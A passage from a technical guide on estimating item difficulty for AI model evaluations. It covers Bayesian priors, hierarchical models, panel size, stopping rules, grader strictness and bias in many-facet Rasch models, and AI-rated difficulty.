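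A graded item can have a finite estimate for one threshold and an infinite estimate for the other. If 20 models of ability 0 produce 12 incorrect answers, 8 partially correct ones and no correct ones, the lower threshold is about 0.4 at a discrimination of 1. The estimated upper threshold can increase without limit, as can the estimated difficulty of an item that every model fails.

When no model receives the middle grade on an item, the two thresholds in the graded response model become equal, because any distance between them would predict some partially correct answers. In the partial credit model, the lower threshold goes to plus infinity and the upper one to minus infinity, while their average stays finite. The scores are therefore enough to estimate the item's overall difficulty, but not where partial credit begins or ends.

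### What a prior adds

A prior is a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before anyone looks at the scores. A bell-shaped prior makes very large difficulties improbable, so the estimate stops where the improvement in fit no longer outweighs the prior. The table shows the result for the item that 20 models of ability 0 all failed, using priors centered on 0:

| Standard deviation of the prior | Most probable difficulty | 95% credible interval |
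|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.1 to 3.5 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.7 to 5.9 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 2.2 to 10.3 |

A 95% credible interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value, if the prior and the response model are right. The top of the interval depends almost entirely on the prior, because we can't tell from the scores whether an item is very hard or impossible, but the bottom depends on it much less. We can also estimate a lower bound without a prior, since 20 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time if the difficulty were below about 1.8. "At least 1.8" therefore describes what we know about this item better than "3.2" does.

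For discrimination, evaluators often use a log-normal prior, which allows only positive values. If the prior has a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, then for the item that perfectly separates ten weak models from ten strong ones, the posterior for log discrimination peaks where discrimination is about 2.5. With five models on each side, the peak would be at about 1.9, even though the separation is still perfect, because the prior has more influence when there are fewer models.

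For the graded item with no correct answers, putting the prior with a standard deviation of 2 on both thresholds gives an upper threshold of about 3.2, almost the same as for the item that every model failed. Another option is a Dirichlet prior, which works like adding a few imaginary answers to each grade. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) uses one to estimate average scores under any graded rubric. With one imaginary answer per grade, the counts of 12, 8 and 0 become 13, 9 and 1, which puts the upper threshold at about 3.1. Half an imaginary answer per grade would put it at 3.7, and without a prior it would have no finite estimate.

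### Hierarchical Bayesian estimation and HiBayES

An evaluator can estimate the center and spread of the prior from the data instead of choosing them in advance. A hierarchical Bayesian model does this by assigning probability distributions to the unknown abilities and difficulties, and also to the average and spread of the difficulties. The result is partial pooling, in which each item's estimated difficulty moves toward the average of the other items. The estimate moves more when the item has few scores and only slightly when it has many.

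Suppose difficulties average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. An item with an estimate of 3 would shrink to about 1.9 if its standard error were 0.74, but only to about 2.7 if its standard error were 0.32. Shrinking estimates toward the average reduces the average error across all items, but it also makes unusual items look more ordinary. If a test mixes short factual questions with long agent tasks, estimating a separate average for each type is better.

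Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present the UK AI Security Institute's framework and software for fitting such models. Their most relevant example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents in three difficulty levels. They ran four language models, two of them at several settings of reasoning effort, with about ten attempts per task. All attempts were scored pass or fail. The fitted equation was:

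log-odds of success = AI model + difficulty level + effect of reasoning effort + task

The task term measures how much easier a task is than others at its level, so reversing its sign gives a difficulty. On most tasks, the language models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. Many of these tasks would have no finite difficulty estimate if fitted on their own, but partial pooling gives them one.

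Luettgau and colleagues compared this equation with and without extra variation in success rates around the predicted values. Allowing the extra variation improved the expected accuracy on new data, as measured by the WAIC criterion. That fits the earlier point that repeated attempts share a model's particular strengths and gaps. In their formula, with a moderate amount of extra variation (a precision parameter of 1), ten attempts give only as much information as about 1.8 independent ones.

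The priors in the GAIA example need checking before anyone reuses them for item calibration. The prior for the spread of task effects puts 95% of its probability below about one logit. If the true standard deviation across tasks were 3 logits, then even an evaluator who knew each task's difficulty exactly would estimate it at about 2.8 with 165 tasks and only 1.9 with 10, so a small test would look more uniform than it is. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking whether scores simulated from the priors alone look realistic, which would reveal this kind of problem.

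They wanted to measure the effect of reasoning effort, not to build a reusable set of calibrated tasks, which would require more than four language models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* later compared two ways of estimating the effect of reasoning on an agent benchmark. Its hierarchical estimates were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups of results. This is encouraging for small datasets, but like the earlier study, the comparison concerned the performance of AI models and did not test estimates of item difficulty.

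### A split-half test of discrimination

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested how much priors help on real data. They fitted 2PL models to eight safety benchmarks, using right-or-wrong scores from up to 192 language models. They split the language models at random into two halves, calibrated the items separately on each, and picked the 25 items with the highest discrimination in the first half. They then checked how much of that discrimination remained in the second. The table shows averages over ten random splits.

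| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | Retained with priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The loss occurs because many of the highest estimates were high by chance in the first half. This loss matters a great deal for adaptive testing because information depends on the square of discrimination. An item that retains 28% of its estimated discrimination provides at most 8% of the expected peak information, and one that retains 68% provides 46%. Even with priors, a test built from the items with the highest estimates will be noticeably less precise than it looks.

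High retention alone isn't a sufficient reason to prefer a prior. An extremely strong prior would give every item the same discrimination regardless of the data, and retention would be 100%. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report that their priors left most item estimates unchanged, so an overly strong prior is a less likely explanation for their result. Their random splits also put related language models in both halves, so retention could be lower for a panel of models from new families.

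### How precision grows with the panel

Takayama and Shimizu measured the effect of panel size in simulations with 100 items and 25 to 1,000 AI models. With 100 or more models, the standard errors of difficulty and discrimination were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of models, so halving the error requires four times as many models. This held for right-or-wrong scores, fractional scores and mixtures of the two, although fractional scores had smaller errors at every panel size.

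Below 100 models, things can be much worse than the rule suggests. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (2025) calibrated 100 right-or-wrong mathematics items on subsets of 140 language models and compared the results with a calibration on all 140:

| Language models | Error in discrimination | Error in the difficulty parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28.8 | 18.6 |
| 75 | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
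| 125 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

If errors shrank with the square root of the number of models, going from 50 to 100 models would cut them by about 30%, but they fell by more than 95%. The paper attributes the unusable estimates at 50 models to near-unanimous failures and perfect separation, because the fit had no priors to limit their effect. Adding the length of each model's reasoning as a second data source reduced the errors at 50 models to 3.9 and 2.3, but slightly increased them at 75. The comparison also overstates the accuracy of the larger subsets, since they overlap with the benchmark calibration, where 125 of the 140 models were the same.

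Large panels of models give stable difficulty estimates. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* calibrated all 14,042 MMLU questions on two separate groups of 500 models, and the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. If difficulties have a standard deviation of 2 logits, this correlation implies an error of about 0.18 logits per question. By the square-root rule, the error with 50 models would be about 0.56 logits, though the mathematics results suggest it would be larger without priors.

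Graded scores add another limit, because the precision of a threshold estimate depends mainly on how many answers fall on the less common side of the threshold. If 2% of answers from 400 models of similar ability get full marks, there are only eight such answers, and the standard error of the top threshold is about 0.36 logits. With 100 models there would be two, and the standard error would be about 0.71.

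The square-root rule also assumes that the AI models are independent. Suppose 100 models come from 20 families of five, and departures from the fitted curve have a correlation of 0.5 within a family. The panel then gives about as much information as 33 independent models. *Latency-Response Theory Model* suggests giving each family its own shared prior for ability. This would account for families being strong or weak overall, but not for an item being unusually hard for one family. Modeling that requires a separate effect for each family-item pair, which small panels can rarely estimate well.

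### When to stop collecting answers

Pilditch's tool optstop checks during an evaluation whether the estimates are precise enough to stop, both for individual items and for groups of items. It has two ways to stop for ordinal scores.

The first rule requires a narrow credible interval (97% by default) for the most common grade, together with low entropy. Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread across the grades, so it is low when one grade dominates. Requiring both makes optstop less likely to stop just because the first few answers happened to agree. The second rule is for items or groups where no grade dominates, and it stops the run when the credible interval for the entropy is narrow enough. This rule ended the run in Pilditch's test with mid-range writing scores.

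When performance is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit, which gives rare successes more time to appear. This is sensible for dangerous capabilities, where a single success can matter.

However, these rules can stop sampling too early for item calibration. If 90% of answers to an item get the lowest grade, the most common grade soon becomes clear, but the item's thresholds depend on the other 10%. A calibration should stop only when the interval for every threshold it needs is narrow enough. It must also be able to add AI models when repeated answers stop helping. In the earlier example of repeated answers, reaching a standard error of 0.3 logits would take at least 12 models, no matter how many answers each one gave.

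### Checking the fit

The first check is whether the software found a stable solution. Bayesian software usually runs several chains, which are separate sequences of random samples from the probability distribution. Luettgau and colleagues check that the chains agree (an R-hat statistic close to 1), that there are enough effectively independent samples, and that there are few or no divergences, which are warnings that the sampling may be unreliable.

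Maximum likelihood fitting also shows signs of failing to find the best solution. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a four-parameter model, which includes a guessing rate and a ceiling below 100%. On several benchmarks it fitted worse than the three-parameter model it extends, which is impossible if the software has found the best solution for both. Without priors, fits of the 2PL and the richer models also reached the iteration limit on most benchmarks.

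A stable solution can still fit the scores poorly. For graded items, the evaluator should group the AI models by ability and, in each group, compare the number of answers at each grade with the number the fitted model predicts. Simulating new score tables from the fitted model shows how large a difference chance alone would produce. Yen's Q3, described earlier, checks whether scores on pairs of items remain correlated after accounting for ability.

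Choosing how many parameters to use is harder, because the standard criteria can give different answers. On all eight safety benchmarks, AIC favored the 2PL over the Rasch model, while BIC favored the Rasch model on seven. Both criteria measure fit the same way, but the penalty for an extra parameter is 2 points in AIC and about 5 in BIC with around 170 language models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 2PL because the estimated discriminations varied about tenfold within each benchmark. Some of that variation is probably noise, given how much of it disappeared in their split-half test. A better guide is how well each model predicts scores left out of the fit, and the Rasch model did better on this with Wang and colleagues' nine models.

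Finally, the evaluator should refit the items with a wider and a narrower prior, and on random halves of the panel. These checks take very little compute compared with collecting the answers. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used about 280 GPU-hours to run roughly 100 language models on two benchmarks, but less than one CPU-hour to fit 159 IRT models to the right-or-wrong results. If an item's difficulty changes substantially with the prior, the evaluator should report that difficulty as a lower or upper limit.

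### What to publish with a difficulty

NIST lists inaccurate estimates of uncertainty among the common problems in benchmark reports. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) similarly criticizes an earlier neural-network calibration for selecting items using single best estimates without their uncertainty. A difficulty of 3.2 could come from hundreds of informative answers or from 20 failures and a prior, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

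For the graded item with no correct answers, a useful record would look like this:

| Information | Example |
|---|---|
| Ordinal model | Graded response model, discrimination fixed at 1 |
| Category counts | 12 incorrect, 8 partially correct, 0 correct |
| Lower threshold | 0.3, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 1.1 |
| Upper threshold | 3.2, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 5.9; no answers above it |
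| Prior | Mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for each threshold |
| Panel | 20 named AI models of ability 0, one answer each, with versions, tools, settings and dates |

Checking the category counts is the quickest way to spot a threshold that depends mostly on the prior. A later user can check the panel to see whether the item has been tried on models like the one they want to test. The record should also identify the version of the scoring instructions.

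Publishing the individual scores is better still, because others can then refit the difficulties with different priors or an ordinal model. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a science of AI evaluation needs such item-level data. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a shared format for these data and uses them to estimate item difficulties on three datasets. If the questions are dangerous or could leak into training data, evaluators can release the scores under item codes and keep the text private.

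## Separating item difficulty from grader strictness

A grade depends on the grader as well as the answer, but the calibrations so far have ignored the grader. Suppose one grader marks every answer to a chemistry item, another marks every answer to a biology item, and models of ability 0 pass each item 27% of the time. The chemistry item might have a difficulty of 1 and a grader of average strictness, while the biology item might have a difficulty of 0 and a grader one logit stricter than average. Both combinations predict the same pass rate at every level of ability, so collecting more answers or adding more models can't show which item is harder.

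### Overlaps that make the two separable

Separating item difficulty from grader strictness requires at least two graders to mark the same item. Ideally they mark the same answers, so that differences in the answers can't explain differences in the grades. Suppose two graders each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. They agree on 70, only the first grader passes another 20, and only the second passes the last 10. Under the Rasch model, only the 30 disagreements carry information about relative strictness. The second grader is stricter by about ln(20/10), or 0.69 logits, with a standard error of 0.39, so even 100 shared answers give only a rough estimate.

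The graders don't all have to mark every item. If grader 1 marks items A and B, grader 2 marks B and C, and grader 3 marks C and D, the shared items connect all three graders. But error accumulates with each link between graders. Comparing A with D requires two estimates of relative strictness, and if each has a standard error of 0.39 logits, their combined standard error is about 0.55 logits.

If grader 1 marks only items A and B while grader 2 marks only items C and D, the evaluator can compare A with B and C with D, but not A with C. Having every model answer all four items doesn't help, because adding 1 to the difficulties of C and D and subtracting 1 from grader 2's strictness leaves every predicted score unchanged. An evaluator can check any grading plan before collecting data by looking for a shift that would change some difficulties but none of the predicted scores.

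Assigning each tested model its own grader, who marks that model's answers to every item, does less harm to difficulty estimates. The grader's strictness then gets mixed up with the model's ability, but the items remain comparable.

Human testing programs need careful plans because no person can mark everything, but AI graders often can. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI graders score 977 Brazilian student essays three times each. The whole audit, which also covered English essays, took about 110,000 calls and cost around $460. With every essay scored by every grader, plain averages ranked the graders' strictness in the same order as the statistical models did.

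Grading the same answers more times gives more information about the graders than about the item. If eight models each answer an item once and five graders mark every answer, there are 40 grades but only eight answers. Sunkavalli's confidence intervals account for this by resampling whole essays together with all their grades.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model extends the rating scale model with a term for the grader:

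log(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = ability − item difficulty − grader strictness − category threshold k

A facet is anything that systematically affects the score, such as the item or the grader. Suppose an AI model of ability 0 answers item A, with difficulty 0, and item B, with difficulty 1. A lenient grader has a strictness of −0.5 and a strict grader has a strictness of 0.5. With category thresholds of −1 and +1, the equation gives these probabilities:

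| Item | Grader | Incorrect | Partially correct | Correct | Expected score out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lenient | 12% | 55% | 33% | 1.21 |
| A | Strict | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.79 |
| B | Lenient | 33% | 55% | 12% | 0.79 |
| B | Strict | 60% | 37% | 3% | 0.43 |

If the strict grader marks only item A and the lenient grader marks only item B, the items look equally hard. If the graders swap items, B looks two logits harder than A. Comparing the items under the same grader gives the true gap of one logit. With the strict grader, the log-odds of a partially correct grade over an incorrect one are about 0.5 on A and −0.5 on B. On A, the same log-odds are about 1.5 with the lenient grader and 0.5 with the strict one, so the graders differ in strictness by about one logit.

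Those two comparisons use only three of the four rows, so we can use the fourth to test the equation. The equation predicts log-odds of 0.5 for the lenient grader on item B. If the actual figure were 1.5, that grader would be unusually generous on B, and a single strictness value would not describe the grader well.

The evaluator also has to choose a zero for strictness. One convention sets the graders' average strictness to 0, but then all the difficulties can shift when a new grader joins. Sunkavalli instead set the strictness of the human reference scores to 0. An item's difficulty then describes how hard it is under human marking, a reference point that is easier to keep fixed.

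Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, point out that the basic equation assumes all graders are equally consistent and all items discriminate equally well. Their extension, developed for human graders, relaxes both assumptions and also lets a grader's marks depend on the previous test taker or change over a long session. An AI grader might compare an answer with the previous one if it marks them in a batch, but it can't if it marks each in a separate call.

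### What interactions reveal

A grader may be strict on some items and lenient on others, or favor some models. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, present the UK AI Security Institute's framework for detecting these patterns while evaluating models. It uses ordered logistic regression, with an answer's position on the hidden quality scale given by:

position = average + grader + tested model + item + interactions

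A high item effect means an easy item and a high grader effect means a lenient grader, so reversing the signs gives difficulty and strictness. All the paper's examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can detect but provide no evidence about real graders.

A grader-by-item interaction means that an item's measured difficulty depends on who grades it. With the forged letter dated 1955, a grader that misses the ZIP code might give full marks to an answer that confidently names a building, so the item would look easy with that grader and hard with the others. Subtracting the grader's average strictness would not fix this, so the evaluator should read the disputed answers and improve the scoring guidance.

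In one of the simulated examples, two models each answer four items 25 times. Item 1 is clearly easier than average, item 4 is clearly harder, and the grader-by-item effects are close to zero. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when graders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance, is below zero but rises substantially after Dubois and colleagues remove each grader's average strictness. The simulated graders disagree mainly about how high to score overall, so one correction per grader is enough to make the item difficulties comparable.

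A grader-by-model interaction can reveal favoritism, such as an AI grader preferring answers from its own model family. Suppose grader A, from family A, places model A 0.8 logits ahead of model B, while grader B, from family B, places it only 0.2 ahead. Model A may really be better, so neither figure alone is evidence of bias. The difference of 0.6 shows that at least one grader is stricter with one model than with the other, but not which grader. A human grader or an AI grader from a third family could help identify which.

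If every grader marks every model on every item, favoritism mainly distorts the ability estimates. It can also distort the difficulty estimates if different graders mark different items. For example, if grader A favors model family A, an item it marked would look too easy if the evaluator pretested that item mostly on family A.

Estimating grader-by-item interactions takes a lot of data. Five graders and 50 items add 196 free interaction effects, so it is sensible to use a hierarchical model that pulls uncertain effects toward zero. Dubois and colleagues also suggest ignoring a grader effect if its whole credible interval lies between −0.18 and 0.18 logits. In their comparison of one human with one AI grader, the coefficient is half the gap between the two, so this rule would allow a gap of up to 0.36 logits. A gap of that size may be fine for comparing two very different models, but it is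 quite large for an item bank meant for long-term use.

### How much real AI graders differ

In Sunkavalli's audit, AI graders differed widely in strictness. Essays were scored on a scale of 0 to 1,000, the sum of marks on five criteria. The most lenient grader, Llama 3.3 70B, scored them 30 points above the human reference on average, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. This 219-point gap corresponds to 2.7 logits, so the choice of grader alone could make an easy item look hard. On four sets of English essays, the AI graders' average scores spanned 15% to 33% of the score range, while those of two trained humans differed by about 1%.

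Correlation with human scores, the usual check on a grader, would miss a difference in strictness because it doesn't change when a grader takes the same number of points off every essay. All 12 AI graders had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56.

Calibration also depends on whether a grader is equally strict on every item. The Brazilian essays answered eight writing prompts, and the interaction between grader and prompt accounted for only 1.0% of the variance in scores, compared with 16.7% for the grader's average strictness. One correction per grader would therefore work fairly well across those prompts. But they were all essay questions with the same rubric, and a grader's strictness could vary much more across a test that mixes different kinds of item.

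Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, found less uniform strictness when nine AI graders applied a ten-item questionnaire about hate speech to human-written comments. They kept the comment scores and item difficulties from an earlier human calibration fixed, then estimated how each AI grader departed from them. Of the 90 combinations of grader and item, 30 had a statistically significant interaction, compared with about nine expected by chance at 10%, the loosest significance level they mark. The AI graders were more likely to apply the overall "hate speech" label than their average strictness predicted, and generally less likely to rate a comment as dehumanizing people or calling for violence or genocide.

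These interactions also affected the item difficulties. When Sachdeva and Boudol calibrated the questionnaire on the AI graders alone, the three most extreme items moved further apart and two items changed rank. The comments kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the human and AI scales. Graders can therefore agree closely about which answers are better even when the item difficulties differ. The comparison mixed five-category and two-category ratings, and its questions describe features of a comment rather than test a model's ability.

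Graders can also differ in which answers they find hard to judge. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 AI graders with eight people on 1,600 news summaries, each rated from 1 to 5 on four criteria. They fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to the AI and human ratings, then measured how far the actual ratings differed from the models' predictions. They call the average difference "residual hardness". It describes how unpredictable the grading is, unlike item difficulty, which describes how hard it is to earn a high grade.

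The AI and human estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for summary quality but only 0.145 for residual hardness. Noise could explain some of the weakness, because each human figure averages just eight distances. The 17 AI graders were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters. However, when Cong and colleagues compared only the larger AI graders with the three human experts, the rank correlation was 0.69 for quality but only 0.09 for hardness.

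The mismatch depended on the criterion being graded. On factual consistency with the source article, 75% of the summaries were hard for the AI graders and 51% were hard for people, where "hard" means above that group's overall median difficulty. On coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. An evaluator with a limited budget for human grading could therefore spend more of it on items that require checking facts against a source. Correcting for average strictness would not remove these local errors.

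### Does a rubric solve the problem?

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, reports a much more encouraging result. Six AI configurations answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, and the same six graded every answer three times. Which answer they were grading explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, and which configuration did the grading explained only 0.2%. Sunkavalli's figures look very different:

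| Source of variance | Lin | Sunkavalli |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, including its question | 95.6% | 60.2% |
| The grader's average strictness | 0.2% | 16.7% |
| Interaction between grader and answer or question | 4.3% | 15.3% |
| Repeated grading of the same answer | Averaged over three gradings | 7.8% |

Averaging Sunkavalli's three gradings in the same way would leave the grader's share at about 18%, so averaging doesn't explain the gap. Having a rubric doesn't explain it either, since Sunkavalli's graders also had one, with five official criteria. The more likely explanation is that most of Lin's questions came with an official answer. When Lin removed the detailed criteria and score levels from 12 of the questions but kept any official answer, reliability (on a scale from 0 to 1) hardly changed, going from 0.880 to 0.888. When Lin removed the official answers too, reliability fell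 to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks.

The choice of graders probably also matters. Lin used six configurations, running GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 at three levels of reasoning effort each. Two stronger models gave similar scores in a check, but those models came from the same two families. Sunkavalli's 12 graders came from four providers and included several older models.

Lin's analysis counts each combination of a question and a model as an "answer", so the 95.6% includes differences between easy and hard questions. It doesn't show that graders can separate models on a single item. On the essays, they mostly couldn't, because the six models' scores differed by at most 4% of full marks, with or without a rubric. The essays may have been equally good, but no human marked them, so there is no way to tell.

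Even a 0.2% share can matter for difficulty. Lin's six graders gave average scores ranging from 86.2% to 88.9% of full marks. Treated as pass rates, the lowest and highest averages are about 0.25 logits apart, because the same gap in percentage points is larger in logits near the top of the scale. Lin's result is good evidence that strictness is a minor problem for questions with an answer key and graders like these, but it gives much less reason to skip the correction for essays, advice or other answers that require judgment.

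### When the prompt or grader version changes

Changing the grading prompt can change how strict an AI grader is. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their ten questions, four of the nine graders became significantly stricter. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of giving the next higher rating fell by almost half. Sunkavalli found that rewording the rubric left the ranking of graders by strictness mostly intact in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

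Choi and colleagues made smaller edits to the grading prompt, adding typos and line breaks and substituting synonyms. They fitted the graded response model with each version of the prompt as an item, so the thresholds describe grading prompts rather than test questions. None of the seven graders met the study's standards for both prompt consistency and reliability on every criterion. Scores for images were the most sensitive to wording, although the rankings from each individual prompt were reliable. More detailed instructions generally improved consistency. For three criteria in a dialogue test, moving from a three-point to a five-point scale improved reliability, but moving to seven points did not consistently improve it further.

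Choi and colleagues' analysis can't show whether one grader is stricter than another. They calibrated each grader separately and assumed the same distribution of answer quality each time, so a uniformly strict grader simply gets higher thresholds. Comparing strictness requires a shared scale, as in the many-facet model.

Model updates can cause even larger changes than prompt edits. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer graders on the same essays:

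| Change of grader | Change in average score out of 1,000 | Change in strictness, logits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | −0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | +1.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | +0.23 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | −1.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | +0.87 |

The direction of a change in strictness isn't predictable even within one product line, since Sonnet became more lenient and then much stricter. Suppose an evaluator calibrated items with Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and then switched to Sonnet 4.6. If strictness changed as it did on the essays, a new model scored with the stored difficulties would look 1.6 logits weaker than an equally able older model. New items would look 1.6 logits harder than equally difficult old ones if the evaluator kept the panel's abilities fixed. A test that gains new items every few months could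 end up with difficulties that partly reflect when each item was pretested.

To detect a change in strictness between grader versions, the evaluator can store a fixed set of answers with their original grades and have the new version grade them again. The answers haven't changed, so a consistent difference must come from the grader. The original grades matter because the old version may become unavailable, as Claude Sonnet 4 did for Sunkavalli partway through the study.

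Regrading 20 essays would have caught four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Catching the 19-point Opus change would have taken about 100 essays. The effect of an update varies from essay to essay, with a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points. If the standard deviation is 50, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of about 11, so a 19-point shift could easily be noise. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 5. The size of the fixed set should depend on the smallest change that would matter for the test.

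The fixed answers also need to cover every grade. On two of the four English essay sets, the AI graders' scores fell further below human scores for good essays than for weak ones. A new version of a grader could become stricter about full marks without changing how it awards partial credit, which would raise an item's upper threshold but not its lower one. If the shift is the same across all items and thresholds, the evaluator can subtract it from the new difficulties. If it differs between items, each affected item needs its own regraded answers and new thresholds. An evaluator with 50 items and 20 stored answers for each would have to regrade 1,000 answers, which is affordable with most AI graders.

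A grader's strictness on one test can't be assumed to hold on another. On the same Brazilian essays, asking for one overall score instead of five separate marks changed some graders' strictness by almost 0.8 standard deviations of the human scores. The fixed answers should therefore come from the test whose difficulty estimates the evaluator wants to protect.

### Joint models for human and automatic scores

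A strictness term moves all of a grader's marks in one direction. But an AI grader can also pass some wrong answers and fail some right ones, which makes hard items look easier and easy items look harder. Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*, model these errors directly. They treat the human score as correct and the automatic score as an imperfect copy of it. For a pass-or-fail item:

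P(automatic pass) = false-pass rate + (1 − false-pass rate − false-fail rate) × P(human pass)

Suppose an automatic grader fails 10% of the answers that human graders would pass and passes 10% of those they would fail. Models of ability 0 answer two items with difficulties of −2 and 2. Human graders would pass 88% of the answers to the first item and 12% of the answers to the second. The automatic grader passes 80% and 20%, which correspond to Rasch difficulties of about −1.4 and 1.4. The gap between the items therefore shrinks from 4 logits to about 2.8. Subtracting the same strictness value from both difficulties can't restore the gap, because the grader's errors moved them in opposite directions.

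The evaluator can estimate the two error rates from a sample of answers with both human and automatic scores. The simpler version of the joint model keeps each item's rates constant, while the other lets them vary with ability, for example because strong test takers write more convincing wrong answers. For items with more than two grades, the two rates become a table with the probability of each automatic grade for every human grade. Three grades require six independent rates per item, some of which may depend on very few answers.

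Bengs and colleagues tested the models only on right-or-wrong items and human test takers. In simulations where automatic graders passed too many wrong answers, ignoring the grading errors overestimated ability by about 0.3 logits. The constant-rate and varying-rate versions both removed most of this bias. However, on tests with 50 items or fewer, the constant-rate version was less accurate overall than ignoring the errors. The varying-rate version needed at least 1,000 test takers for reliable error estimates, and most panels of AI models are far smaller.

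They also used data from 9,433 German students who took the 2012 PISA reading test, with two automatic graders scoring eight open-ended items. On one item, the older grader passed 49% of the answers that humans had marked wrong. Across all students, correcting for grading errors barely changed how closely the ability estimates matched those from human scores. But among students with at least one misgraded answer, the constant-rate version raised the correlation from 0.30 to 0.39 with the older grader and from 0.24 to 0.42 with the newer one. The varying-rate version did slightly worse than the constant-rate one, even though the rate of false passes varied with ability on seven of the eight items.

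The study took the item difficulties as known from human scoring and estimated only ability. This suggests having people grade the pretest, so that the stored difficulties refer to human marking, and using an AI grader with known error rates for later models. The joint model's main weakness is that it counts every disagreement as the AI grader's mistake, even when the human was careless or the guidance was ambiguous. The many-facet model can treat human and AI graders equally, but it has no separate rates for false passes and false failures. An evaluator who suspects both problems should have at least two people mark part of the sample independently before estimating the AI grader's error rates.

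## Estimating difficulty without a pretest

Pretesting items on AI models is expensive. The pretest by Wang and colleagues took 180,000 answers per category. It can also leak items. Sending a confidential item to a commercial model reveals it to the company behind that model, and if the item ends up in training data, later models may answer it easily. A pretest panel also can't include models that don't exist yet, which matter most for an item that evaluators hope to use for years.

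Designers of human tests also worry about cost and leaks, so they have looked for ways to estimate difficulty from the item itself. They can predict difficulty from the item's text, describe what the item demands, simulate people's answers, or ask someone to rate how hard it is. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from human examinees, and much of it from items scored as right or wrong.

### Ratings by experts and AI models

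Experts vary widely in how well they judge difficulty. Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, cite studies of human tests in which the correlation between experts' ratings and measured difficulty ranged from about 0 to 0.9. Averaging several experts' ratings often helps. In one of those studies, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.85 for individual raters and at least 0.80 for averaged ratings. According to *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), test makers seldom use expert ratings on a large scale because the ratings are subjective and agree only weakly with measured difficulty.

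Another problem is that experts rating an AI test tend to imagine a person taking it. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) makes this criticism of the difficulty labels on several well-known benchmarks, including GPQA. The criticism is consistent with the weak relationship, described earlier, between GPQA-Diamond's labels and its measured difficulties.

AI models can rate items much more cheaply than experts. Kolesnikova and colleagues had GPT-4o, DeepSeek Chat and Qwen 3 rate the difficulty of open-ended problems from a Dutch online learning system, 60 in each of six areas of primary-school mathematics. They compared the ratings with Rasch difficulties estimated from thousands of pupils' right-or-wrong answers.

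In the absolute format, the AI model saw one problem and estimated the share of pupils who would solve it, to one decimal place. In the pairwise format, it saw two problems and chose the harder one. The researchers collected judgments on all 1,770 pairs in each area and turned them into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A judged harder than B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(difficulty of A − difficulty of B)))

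They also tried giving the AI model two example problems with known difficulties, and averaging its possible answers, weighted by the probability it assigned to each, instead of using only its final answer. For example, if it gave 0.6 a probability of 70% and 0.7 a probability of 30%, the estimate would be 0.63. The table shows the average rank correlation between the estimates and the problems' difficulty for pupils.

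| Setup | Absolute rating | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Final answer, with two examples | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Answer probabilities, with two examples | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Part of the pairwise advantage probably comes from avoiding ties. A rating with one decimal place has only 11 possible values, so many of the 60 problems must tie. Using the answer probabilities breaks these ties, which alone closed more than half of the gap. Pairwise comparison also averages out some errors, since each problem appears in 59 comparisons. It also doesn't require the rater to know how good the pupils are in general. With both refinements, the remaining gap was small enough to be due to chance for GPT-4o and DeepSeek, but not for Qwen.

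The results behind these averages differ widely between areas. With final answers only, pairwise comparison reached 0.84 on addition and 0.62 on word problems, while absolute rating reached only 0.25 on word problems. Most open-ended AI evaluations resemble word problems more than sums, so the lower figures are more relevant. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from 1,770 for 60 items to 124,750 for 500, although an evaluator could choose to compare only a sample.

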